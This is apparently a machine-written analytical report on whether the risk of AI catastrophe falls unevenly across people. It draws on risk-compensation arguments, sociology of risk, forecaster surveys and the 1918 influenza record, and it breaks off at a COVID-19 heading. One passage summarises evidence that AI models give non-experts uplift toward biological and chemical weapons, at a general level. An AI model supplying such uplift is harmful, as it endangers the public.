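# Is exposure to catastrophic AI risk unevenly distributed?

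## Why it matters who bears the risk

Advanced artificial intelligence may make a few firms extraordinarily rich, and it may also kill a great many people. Some philosophers and policy researchers argue that people whose lives AI developers put at risk have a claim on the developers' profits, and that everyone alive has this claim because everyone is at risk. The risk may still be greater for some people than for others. A fisherman on a remote Pacific island and a clerk in Washington would both die if AI caused human extinction, but if it caused a war, a pandemic or a long power failure, one could easily die and the other survive.

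### The girl in the village

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) gives the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Suppose others build a superintelligence, a general AI that thinks far better than humans. If it destroys humanity, she dies with everyone else, though she had no part in building it and nobody asked for her consent.

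The transition to superintelligence carries some existential risk, and every living person bears that risk whether or not they agreed to it. It is unfair for one party to impose a risk on another and keep all the gains. So if things turn out well, the girl should receive "some commensurate portion of the benefits". Bostrom and colleagues assume this norm of fairness without defending it, so their conclusion applies only to people who give fairness some weight in judging policy.

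They then generalise the idea into the Risk Compensation Principle, under which public policy should consider arranging compensation for people on whom somebody else's activity imposes a probable harm. The principle matters most where payment after the event is impossible, because the victim is dead or because the party at fault has neither the money nor the insurance to pay. Both would be true in a mass catastrophe. Courts can make a careless driver pay the person he injured, but they could do very little for the victims of a disaster that killed millions. Compensation therefore has to go to people for bearing the risk, in the futures where the harm does not happen.

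Bostrom and colleagues also caution that developers spread benefits as well as dangers, so a policy that charged them for the dangers without crediting them for the benefits could produce worse incentives than one that ignored both. By the same logic, some of the girl's compensation might come through benefits such as better medicine, though nothing guarantees that the medicine would reach the people who had faced the most risk.

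If each person's share of the benefits must be "commensurate" with their risk, the shares should be equal only if the risks are equal. Suppose the girl has a 1% chance of dying because of AI and an office worker in a capital city has a 2% chance. The office worker should then get twice as much. The risk of dying through extinction is the same for everyone, since nobody would survive it. But Bostrom and colleagues treat extinction as the extreme case of AI-induced destruction, which leaves room for lesser disasters, and their premise that all humans would bear some risk does not establish that they would bear the same amount. Elsewhere in the paper, they ask only that everybody alive at the transition get "some share of the benefit". A token payment would satisfy that wording, and it could be made without knowing anyone's risk.

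Risk is only one reason to share the gains. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to share in them, based on human rights, the duty to do good when it requires only a modest sacrifice, the luck of where people are born, humanity's common stock of knowledge, and injustice in the world economy. They mention the imposition of risk as a further argument but do not develop it. None of their five main arguments depends on who would die in a catastrophe, so uneven risk would change only what people can claim because of the risk itself. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that everyone may have a claim to something significant while some have a claim to more.

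The money at issue is a windfall, meaning profits from advanced AI far beyond what firms ordinarily earn. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) set the threshold at about 1% of the world's yearly output, a level that no firm they could find had ever reached. They proposed that AI firms sign a voluntary but legally binding pledge to donate part of such profits. In their illustrative scheme, a firm would donate 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of those above 10%. A firm earning $5 trillion in 2060 would donate about $488 billion, or about $49 each if ten billion people shared it evenly. Dafoe and Flynn also worked on this proposal, but its main aims are to address job losses and inequality and to smooth the economic transition. A shorter paper of the same name, by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), is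 closer to the girl's case because it gives particular attention to mitigating harms from the AI that generated the profits.

### How many deaths make a catastrophe

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define human extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. They distinguish it from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, both of which people could survive. They point out that extinction needs a separate argument because people live in different places and circumstances, and some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. These differences are also a reason to expect the harm from any catastrophe short of extinction to fall unevenly.

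From here on, an AI catastrophe means an event to which AI contributes materially and which kills or ruins very many people but leaves survivors. Writers disagree enormously about how many is "very many". California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, defines a risk as catastrophic if a developer's model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example. The highest threshold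 is in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a May and June 2026 survey of LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts and forecasters. Panel members estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive (over 800 million) die within five years.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also use a tenth of humanity as the threshold, but they count everyone a disaster affects, not only those it kills. They give as an example of a catastrophe the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people. That was well under a tenth of the world's population at the time, so the pandemic would not meet LEAP's threshold.

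Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend heavily on the threshold used. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median chance that a tenth of humanity would die in an AI-related catastrophe by the same year was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Some thresholds can also be met by financial damage alone. The 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted put the chance of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5% by 2030, assuming no new safeguards, but their definition would include a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. These thresholds also generally have no upper limit, so a forecast that more than a tenth of humanity will die includes the possibility that everybody will.

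The threshold for a catastrophe affects who bears the risk, because smaller catastrophes are more local. LEAP's forecasters most often expected the 50-death event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. If a control system fails at a chemical plant, the deaths are among people who work there or live downwind. A catastrophe that killed 800 million people would have to affect more than one country unless it happened in India or China, the only countries with populations that large.

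A little arithmetic shows how the room for inequality shrinks as the toll rises. If an event kills a fraction *f* of the world's population, then the average person's chance of dying in it is *f*. Nobody's chance can be greater than 1. The worst-placed person's chance is therefore at most 1/*f* times the average. With a world population of about 8.3 billion, the limits are these:

| Deaths in the event | Who uses this mark | Highest possible chance of death, as a multiple of the average |
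|---|---|---|
| 50 | California Legislature | about 166 million |
| 1 million | Saeri and colleagues | about 8,300 |
| A tenth of humanity | LEAP | 10 |
| Everyone | Sienicki and Sienicki, for extinction | 1 |

These figures are upper limits, and a real event could spread its deaths far more evenly. A well-placed person's chance of dying can be zero in every row but the last. Under California's threshold, the risk is very uneven almost by definition. If only the largest disasters count, how uneven it is depends on how each one would unfold.

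The small events are much more likely, but they add very little to the average person's chance of dying. At the minimum size in each of LEAP's forecasts, a 62% chance of 50 deaths adds about 4 in a billion to the average person's risk, while a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity dies adds 1 in 200. Any scheme that paid people for risk would therefore pay almost entirely for the very large disasters, where the risk can't be as unequal but is real for everyone.

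### Being in the path, and withstanding the blow

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) maintains a vocabulary for uneven risk that researchers already use to study earthquakes and floods. Its *Hazard* entry defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. The entry excludes armed conflict, which other bodies of law govern. This report counts war as a hazard because it is one of the likelier ways for AI to contribute to mass death.

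Exposure, in the narrow sense of UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017), is the situation of people and assets located in hazard-prone areas. PreventionWeb's *Exposure*, a UN reference page on disaster risk, illustrates it with two typhoons from 2013. Lekima's winds peaked at about 240 kilometres an hour in October, but it harmed nobody because nobody was in its path. Haiyan struck in November with winds of 315 kilometres an hour, affected 11 million people and caused more than 6,000 casualties. Haiyan was stronger, but Lekima was in the same top category and would also have been a disaster over a populated coast.

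UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make a person or place more susceptible to a hazard's effects. Two neighbours may both lose electricity for a month. One has a stocked pantry and a generator, and the other depends on a dialysis machine. They are equally exposed, but their chances of surviving differ greatly.

Disaster researchers treat risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, so it is zero if any of the three is zero. They also report growing evidence that in extreme hazards, whether people are in the hazard's path matters more than how vulnerable they are. PreventionWeb gives the example of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which put everyone in its path at risk regardless of income or social class. If AI catastrophes are similar, money would protect people mainly by letting them be somewhere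 else. The tsunami only partly supports this, though, because people who were all at risk may not have been equally likely to die.

AI researchers use the terms "exposure" and "vulnerability" differently. Saeri and colleagues treat exposure as part of vulnerability, which they define as an actor's contact with or dependence on AI systems together with how much harm the actor would suffer. The experts in their study rated AI users and the general public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks it covered, and rated the firms that supply computing power and data minimally vulnerable to most of them. The experts also assigned the main responsibility for reducing the risks to AI developers and governments. These results are consistent with the complaint behind the Azerbaijan example, that some people create a danger and others bear it. They don't show how the danger is distributed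 among the people who bear it, because the general public includes both a village girl and a banker in Zurich.

The Risk Compensation Principle concerns probable harm, which depends on both whether a disaster reaches someone and what it does to them. From here on, "exposure" therefore refers more broadly to a person's overall chance of death or comparable loss from an AI catastrophe. This includes the chance of extinction, which is the same for everyone.

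Six features of a person's situation could plausibly change the rest of it:

- Wealth, which pays for food at crisis prices, medical care, and a way out.
- Geography, which decides whether someone lives near a likely target of attack, on a busy route for infection, or in a country that imports its grain.
- Occupation, since a nurse meets a new virus before an accountant does, and since AI may take some people's livelihoods and leave others'.
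- State capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out what it decides, such as closing a border or restoring a power grid.
- Shelter, from a basement that keeps out fallout for a fortnight to a remote island where a community might sustain itself.
- Nearness to AI infrastructure, chiefly data centres and the power stations that feed them, which an enemy might choose to bomb.

Several of these factors tend to occur together. Rich people tend to live in rich countries with capable governments. Place alone already makes a large difference to ordinary mortality. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite UNICEF figures showing that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. The factors can also offset each other. A village may be far from any data centre or missile silo but just as far from a hospital with a ventilator.

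## How much of the risk everyone shares

Sociologists have argued for more than thirty years about whether modern dangers fall on rich and poor alike. Their usual examples are pollution, reactor accidents and nuclear war, but the argument also applies to AI because it depends on how many people would escape a disaster.

### Beck's case that danger levels people

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck made the best-known case for equal exposure to risk in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, a chapter of his book *Risk Society* (1992). He argued that industrial societies used to quarrel mainly over how to divide wealth, but now also quarrel over how to divide the hazards of producing it, such as radiation, toxins in food and dirty air. He summed up the difference as "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". A rich family can buy cleaner food than a poor one, but every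 class drinks water from the same pipe and breathes the same air. Beck thought that as the hazards grow, the rich have fewer ways to avoid them.

He also described a boomerang effect, in which hazards sooner or later hit the people who produce or profit from them. German farmers raised their use of artificial fertiliser from 143 to 378 kilograms per hectare between 1951 and 1983, and such intensive farming often wore out the soil they lived off. Rich countries that hoped to get rid of hazards by moving them overseas got pesticides back in imported fruit, cacao beans and tea. Beck's worst case was a nuclear world war, which would destroy the attacker too and affect rich and poor, north and south alike.

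An AI firm that caused human extinction would be in the attacker's position, since its founders and investors would die along with the girl in Azerbaijan. Her complaint about fairness would still be valid, because the founders and investors chose to take a risk that she did not choose.

Beck wrote that wealth had long gathered at the top of society and risks at the bottom, and that in some respects they still did. Cheap housing stands near factories, and people with savings can move away or keep a second home. He saw the same pattern between countries and spoke of a systematic "attraction" between extreme poverty and extreme risk. His main example was Bhopal in India, where a toxic cloud escaped from a chemical factory in 1984. According to a press report that Beck reprinted, 3,000 people had died by the end of the week and as many as 200,000 were injured. He expected such inequalities to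 fade as the damage grew, but thought a danger would strike friend and foe, city and country alike only in what he called the limiting case.

Smog supports Beck's case less well than nuclear war does. Everyone in a smoggy city is exposed, but some people are more vulnerable than others. Beck himself pointed out that the same pollutant can affect people differently depending on their age, work and diet.

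Beck also warned against averages. When a German expert council reported that the population's exposure to lead was not dangerous "on average", he replied that if two men have two apples and one eats both, they have eaten one each on average. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have the same problem, since a forecast that a tenth of humanity will die could mean one death in ten everywhere, or the deaths of nearly everyone in a few regions and no one elsewhere.

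### The objection that most damage comes in degrees

Critics soon noticed how much of Beck's argument rested on the worst cases. Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, objected that Beck treated a small number of disasters as representative of risk in general. Mythen quoted an earlier critic, Scott, who had complained that differences in the degree of risk vanish "under the umbrella of total catastrophe".

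Curran (2013), in *Risk society and the distribution of bads*, reversed Beck's conclusion. On Curran's reading, Beck could dismiss class only because he treated risk as undifferentiated and catastrophic. Money is useless against a hazard that destroys everybody. But if the damage comes in degrees and people can partly calculate it, those with money will avoid it and leave the dangerous places to others, so wealth matters more as hazards increase.

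This argument depends on relative wealth. Suppose a town has safe houses on a hill for a hundred families, and a thousand families want them. Doubling everyone's income would not get any more families up the hill, because the richest hundred would still outbid the rest. Being outbid matters little when the valley is only less pretty than the hill, but a family living there could die if it floods.

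In a doctoral thesis of the same year, *The Social Production and Distribution of Risk*, Curran supported the argument with evidence on environmental harms and financial risk. Neither involves a sudden disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, so applying the argument to AI catastrophes is an extrapolation. The argument also leaves open whether wealth would protect people. Damage that comes in degrees can always be unequal, but it could depend on where people live instead, and rich people often live in the big cities that an enemy would attack first.

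Beck replied to Curran in *Risk, class, crisis, hazards and cosmopolitan solidarity/risk community* (2013), calling class "too soft a category" to capture the explosiveness of social inequality in a world of global risks. He objected that Curran had looked only at individuals' life chances and had missed systemic risks, which involve states, science, the media and mobile capital. This position is some distance from Beck's earlier claim that smog is democratic. Curran's rejoinder, *What is a critical theory of the risk society?* (2013), took up Beck's distinctions between risk and catastrophe and between individual and systemic risk. In *Beck's creative challenge to class analysis* (2018), Curran credited Beck with partly acknowledging that risks are unequal, but still found significant limits in his account of class.

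Singh and Vale make a similar objection about AI in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute whose latest sources date from 2021. They complain that writing on existential risk dwells on single decisive events, such as the arrival of a hostile superintelligence. They argue that what counts as an existential threat also depends on a society's exposure and vulnerability, which are greater in poorer countries. One of their examples is autonomous weapons, which are operated mostly by richer countries and mostly harm poorer ones. They also cite mining, electronic waste, and call-centre jobs in places like the Philippines. According to one press account from 2021, call centres had used chatbots less than 10% of the time before the Covid pandemic and almost 25% of the time since.

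Singh and Vale conclude from this that the risks AI already poses to poorer countries are as large and as morally significant as the predicted ones. Their evidence does not support this, because they document civilian casualties, lost work and pollution, and none of these comes close to the death of a tenth of humanity. They make a sounder, narrower point that a shock a richer country would absorb can threaten survival where people have no unemployment insurance and the state has little money.

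Beck and Curran are each right about a different kind of event. Extinction is the extreme case of what Beck describes, because everyone dies regardless of wealth. Whether a shelter could let some people survive an attempted extinction is a separate question. Catastrophes with survivors fit Curran's description, at least in that some people could fare far better than others. How unequally people share the overall risk therefore depends on how likely each kind of event is.

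### A formula for exposure

A short formula combines them:

> Exposure = P(extinction) + Σ P(catastrophe) × P(this person dies, given that catastrophe)

P is the chance of an event over a fixed period, such as from now until 2100. The first term, the chance that AI causes human extinction, is the part of the risk that everyone shares. It isn't multiplied by a person's chance of dying in the event, because in an extinction that chance is 1 for everyone.

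The symbol Σ means adding up what follows it for every catastrophe that would leave survivors. What follows is the chance that the catastrophe happens, multiplied by the chance that this person would die in it. For example, if an AI-assisted pandemic has a 2% chance of happening, and would give a nurse a 10% chance of dying and an accountant a 1% chance, it adds 0.2 percentage points to the nurse's exposure and 0.02 to the accountant's. The chance of the pandemic is the same for both, so all the inequality comes from the last factor, the chance of dying if it happens.

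The formula works only if it counts no event twice, so a war that causes a famine is one catastrophe with a single combined death toll. The types of AI risk in the expert study by Saeri and colleagues overlap. An AI that helped somebody make a bioweapon, for example, could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. The study's panel gave 18 of 24 types at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, and those 18 figures alone add up to at least 180%, which is impossible for a probability. Anyone using such figures in the formula would first have to separate the overlapping cases and then remove the purely financial catastrophes.

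An extinction can also begin as a smaller disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a path on which a harmful process spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and the survivors then fail to preserve or rebuild what they need to live. A person on a remote island might outlive a person in a city by several years, but both die of the same event, so it belongs wholly in the first term. Anyone designing payments would have to decide what the extra years are worth. The formula also counts only deaths, so a comparable loss such as permanent destitution would need its own term.

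Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose there is one possible catastrophe with survivors, and it has a 5% chance of happening. It would kill 2% of the people in the safest group and 30% of those in the most exposed group, a fifteenfold gap. The catastrophe then adds 0.1 percentage points to the exposure of a person in the safest group (5% of 2%) and 1.5 points to that of a person in the most exposed group (5% of 30%). The overall result depends on the chance of extinction:

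| Chance of extinction | Exposure, safest group | Exposure, most exposed group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 8 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 11.5% | 1.14 |

Every row has the same catastrophe and the same gap of 1.4 percentage points between the two groups. Extinction adds equally to both groups' risk, so the gap becomes a smaller share of the total as the chance of extinction rises. The shared risk makes up 6% of the most exposed person's total risk when the chance of extinction is 0.1%, and 87% when it is 10%.

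The ratio equals 1 plus the gap divided by the safest person's exposure. With these death rates, the most exposed people face less than twice the risk of the safest if the probability of extinction is above 1.3%, and less than 1.1 times the risk if it is above about 14%.

The death rates in the example are compatible with LEAP's threshold of a tenth of humanity. If everyone belonged to one of the two groups and exactly a tenth died, about 29% of people would be in the more exposed group. If that group were much smaller, the toll would fall towards 2% of humanity, or about 166 million people.

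The ratio depends on how likely extinction is relative to the catastrophe. If the chances of both doubled, everyone's exposure would double, but the ratio would not change. Two forecasters can therefore disagree strongly about how dangerous AI is and still agree about how unevenly the risk is distributed.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

Very few surveys have asked about extinction and survivable catastrophe separately. The most useful one for this purpose, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, is now old. It ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and its organisers published the results in 2023. The participants were experts on various global dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term prediction. They forecast the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and separately the chance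 that it would cause extinction.

The tournament defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. This is looser than the death of every human, but it hardly affects the arithmetic, since 5,000 survivors would be about one person in 1.7 million.

The median forecasts appear below. The catastrophe figures include extinction, so the ratios use the chance of catastrophe minus the chance of extinction, along with the invented death rates of 2% and 30%. Subtracting one median from another gives only a rough estimate, because the median forecaster may be a different person for each question.

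| Forecasters and end date | Extinction | Catastrophe, including extinction | Ratio at death rates of 2% and 30% | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2030 | 0.02% | 0.35% | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| AI experts, 2050 | 1.1% | 5% | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| AI experts, 2100 | 3% | 12% | 1.8 | 4 |
| Superforecasters, 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 10.3 | 100 |
| Superforecasters, 2050 | 0.03% | 0.73% | 5.5 | 24 |
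| Superforecasters, 2100 | 0.38% | 2.13% | 2.2 | 5.6 |

AI experts gave extinction by 2100 about eight times the probability that superforecasters did. They also gave survivable catastrophes about five times the probability, so the ratios are close, at 1.8 and 2.2.

The last column needs no assumption about death rates. It compares someone who would certainly die in every catastrophe short of extinction with someone who would certainly survive them all. The first person's exposure is the chance of any catastrophe, including extinction, and the second person's is the chance of extinction alone. The AI experts' figures for 2100 are 12% and 3%, so the most exposed person could face at most four times the risk of the least exposed. This limit covers only events that kill more than a tenth of humanity. Including smaller disasters would raise it for anyone who lived in the path of several.

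Both groups also expected the mix to change over time. In the AI experts' forecasts, extinction makes up about 6% of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 and 25% of it by 2100. So the risk over the next few years is smaller and much more unevenly shared than the risk over the century. A scheme that compensated people for their risk would divide the money quite differently depending on which period it covered.

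Superforecasters' estimates also suggest that a catastrophe caused by AI would be more likely to end in extinction, which everyone would share, than catastrophes in general. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, their median chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 9% and their median chance of extinction was 1%, about one-ninth as high. For AI alone, the chance of extinction was more than one-sixth the chance of catastrophe. The median domain expert put the chance of catastrophe from all causes at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%.

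There is little reason so far to trust one group over the other. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters' and experts' forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. But accuracy on near-term questions may not carry over to forecasts of extinction by 2100, and only 29 or 30 AI experts answered the questions about AI.

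### Newer forecasts, and how far they move the ratio

The tournament's closest successor is LEAP's 2026 survey, which used the same threshold. The median expert gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2100 if AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. Those estimates rose to 1% and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. In that scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's total catastrophic risk to AI.

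LEAP published no separate forecast of extinction, so the ratio between the risk to the most exposed people and the risk to the safest could vary widely. With a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and the same invented death rates, the ratio is 1.8 if extinction accounts for a quarter of that chance, as in the older forecasts by AI experts. It is 1.3 if extinction accounts for half, and above 10 if extinction accounts for only a hundredth. Everyone is five times as likely to face a catastrophe in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, but the ratio changes only if extinction's share of the total changes.

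Some panel members expected an early disaster to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before any event could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, AI might cause several smaller disasters but never a total one, and more of the remaining risk would be unevenly distributed. Members who doubted that warnings would work have more reason to think that everyone shares a large part of the risk.

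Forecasters disagree about the mix of outcomes as well as the overall danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who held opposing views. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The project defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so some people could survive one.

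Participants also estimated the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within five years. The median answer was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. The sceptics thought this about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe, while the concerned group thought it only 1.6 times as likely. So the sceptics saw much less danger overall, but a larger share of it was danger that some people could survive.

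Most recent estimates give one figure for extinction and other permanent losses together. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed 1,321 AI researchers' answers to a 2023 survey question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0 to 70%. Because people can be disempowered and still be alive, each answer is best read as an upper limit on that researcher's estimate for extinction alone.

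Kauk also put the question to 241 AI language models, whose median answer was 10%. Their answers varied far less than the researchers' did, with the middle 90% falling between 3.5% and 15.8%. This consistency is weak evidence for the figure, because the models probably learned it from what people have written. Of their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

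Some people who work on AI safety give much higher figures. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects three. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

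The next table applies some of these figures to the earlier example, where the survivable catastrophe has a 5% chance and kills 2% of the safest group and 30% of the most exposed. It treats every estimate as an estimate of extinction alone, which makes the ratios for the combined estimates too low.

| Estimate | Figure | Ratio of most exposed to safest |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, low end of the middle 90% | 0% | 15 |
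| Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration | 0.12% | 7.4 |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | 1.27 |
| AI researchers, mean | 16.2% | 1.09 |
| Concerned group in the adversarial collaboration | 20% | 1.07 |
| Irving | 50% | 1.03 |
| AI researchers, high end of the middle 90% | 70% | 1.02 |

At the lowest estimates of extinction risk, some people face fifteen times the risk of others, but at the highest the difference is 2%. The table probably exaggerates the disagreement because it gives a survivable catastrophe the same 5% probability throughout, and people who think extinction is likely tend to think lesser catastrophes are likely too. In the 2022 tournament, each group estimated both probabilities, and the groups' ratios for 2100 differed very little.

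If the chance of extinction is high, the exact chance of lesser catastrophes hardly affects how unequal people's exposure can be. Everyone's chance of dying because of AI is somewhere between the chance of extinction and 100%. If Irving's 50% is right, the most endangered person in the world is at most twice as likely to die because of AI as the safest, whatever pandemics or wars AI might also cause. At 70% the limit is about 1.4 times. At a sceptic's estimate of 0.12%, one person could be more than 800 times as exposed as another. The people most alarmed about AI therefore have the least reason to pay some people much more than others for the risk, while a sceptic who accepts the principle of compensation has to find out who would die in the smaller disasters.

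## Who would die in a pandemic made with AI's help

Pandemics have the best historical record of all the catastrophes that AI might help cause. Officials counted deaths in dozens of places during the influenza pandemic of 1918–20 and in many more during COVID-19, so researchers can compare who died and where. In 1918 poor places fared far worse than rich ones and many of the dead were young adults, while COVID-19 killed mainly old people, who make up a larger share of the population in rich countries.

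### How AI could help someone start one

AI raises the risk of an engineered pandemic mainly by giving expert advice to people who aren't experts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. o3 was released in 2025, and later models are more capable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged that its Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but thought, with some uncertainty, that it could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic also thought that the earlier Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

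An attacker would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Earlier trials of whether AI helps people do this found little or no effect, but they were small and used weaker models. A more recent trial found that models without safeguards helped substantially with stand-in tasks. Experts disagree about whether AI mainly helps beginners or makes skilled attackers more efficient.

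### From release to death

Once a pathogen is spreading, a person's chance of dying depends on whether they catch it, how ill it makes them, whether they get good treatment, and whether food and services keep reaching them. Each of these depends on different factors.

Where people live and what they do for work largely determine whether they catch a pandemic virus. A city with an international airport will usually meet a new virus before a mountain village does. Nurses, bus drivers and meat packers have to work near other people, while an accountant can often work at home. Savings help indirectly, because they let a family stop working for a month. Exposure also depends on whether the government can close the border or trace the contacts of infected people.

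How ill an infected person becomes depends mostly on the pathogen, their age and their health beforehand. Whether they then get oxygen, nursing and drugs depends on wealth and state capacity. Vaccines can prevent infection or make it milder, but only in places that have them.

People who never catch the disease can die too, if the hospital is too full to treat a heart attack or the pharmacy runs out of insulin. Those who depend most on regular deliveries and medical care are in the most danger.

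A person's risk of dying in a pandemic is their chance of infection multiplied by their chance of dying once infected, so a frail person who is never exposed to the virus is safer than a healthy nurse who is exposed to it every day.

### Rich and poor places in 1918

The best evidence on how wealth affected deaths in the 1918 flu pandemic comes from *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality* (Murray, Lopez and colleagues, 2006). It uses death records from 1915 to 1923 to calculate excess mortality, the deaths above the number expected without the pandemic. It then compares excess mortality with income per head and latitude in 27 countries, 24 US states and 9 Indian provinces.

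In the 1918 flu pandemic, the worst-hit place had 31 times the excess mortality of the least affected. Wisconsin lost 0.25% of its people, while India's Central Provinces and Berar lost 7.8%, or about one person in thirteen, according to CIDRAP News' account of the research, *Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million* (2006).

Income explained about half of the variation in mortality between places, and latitude made no significant difference. A place with 10% more income per head had 9% to 10% lower mortality, so a place twice as rich had roughly half the death rate. Murray and colleagues thought income affected mortality mainly through nutrition, other illnesses, conditions in poor communities and basic supportive care. None of these requires a modern hospital, and even rich places had no influenza vaccine or antibiotics in 1918.

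The 31-fold gap is between the average risk in the safest place and the average risk in the most dangerous one. Some people in Wisconsin must have been in more danger than the state's average and others in less, so the gap between the safest and most endangered individuals was wider. Most places, however, were in between the two extremes.

Murray and colleagues also estimated that a similar pandemic in 2004 would have killed 62 million people (their median figure), 96% of them in developing countries. Sub-Saharan Africa alone would have had 29% of the deaths. They expected the burden to fall overwhelmingly on poorer countries however lethal the virus was.

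They projected 297,000 deaths in the United States, about 0.1% of the population, compared with about 1% worldwide. An American would therefore have had about a tenth of the average person's risk. But the US health department expected 1.9 million American deaths in a pandemic like that of 1918. If the department was right and the worldwide total was still 62 million, an American's risk would have been about two-thirds of the average. The estimated gap between rich and poor countries depends heavily on how much one assumes modern wealth would help.

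Two epidemiologists thought the projection too favourable to rich countries. According to CIDRAP News, Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London pointed out that it implied a death rate in the developed world only a third as high as in 1918. Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota argued that rich economies had become fragile because they relied on just-in-time deliveries, had almost no spare hospital capacity and got about 80% of their medicines from abroad. He thought people in poorer countries might cope better with food shortages because more of them knew how to grow food.

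### Class and occupation within a country

Between 1970 and 1990, several historians argued that the 1918 influenza was so infectious that it affected all classes equally, much as Beck said of smog. They noted that the King of Spain fell ill and Prince Erik of Sweden died at 29.

Mamelund, Shelley-Egan and Rogeberg (2021), in *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza*, combined 46 estimates from 35 studies. They looked for evidence on five influenza pandemics but found usable studies only for 1918 and 2009. People of the lowest social status did worse than people of the highest, with an average odds ratio of 1.4 and a plausible range of 1.2 to 1.7. At a ratio of 1.4, if 10 in every 1,000 high-status people had a bad outcome, about 14 in every 1,000 low-status people did.

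That gap is far smaller than the one between Wisconsin and central India, but the two figures measure different things. The outcomes in the 35 studies ranged from infection to death, and the results varied widely. One study in Iran even found that educated people were more likely to catch the 2009 virus. The average also combines studies of individuals with studies of neighbourhoods, and the neighbourhood studies can hide differences between neighbours.

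Mamelund and colleagues expected the gap to widen as outcomes became more serious, because money pays for care. A few studies compared patients who died or needed intensive care with other hospital patients and found no significant difference by status. Perhaps status matters less once someone is in hospital. It's also possible that some of the poorest victims died at home and so were left out of the comparison.

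Occupation can put people at risk in ways that income does not predict. A well-paid hospital doctor may be exposed to the virus much earlier than a poor subsistence farmer. Mamelund and colleagues measured status by occupational class, education, income and crowded housing, so their average cannot separate the danger of a job from the effects of low pay. The danger of a job can also change during a pandemic. Masks and vaccines might protect a nurse within months, and a shop assistant's risk falls sharply if the government closes the shop.

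### COVID-19 and the age of the population

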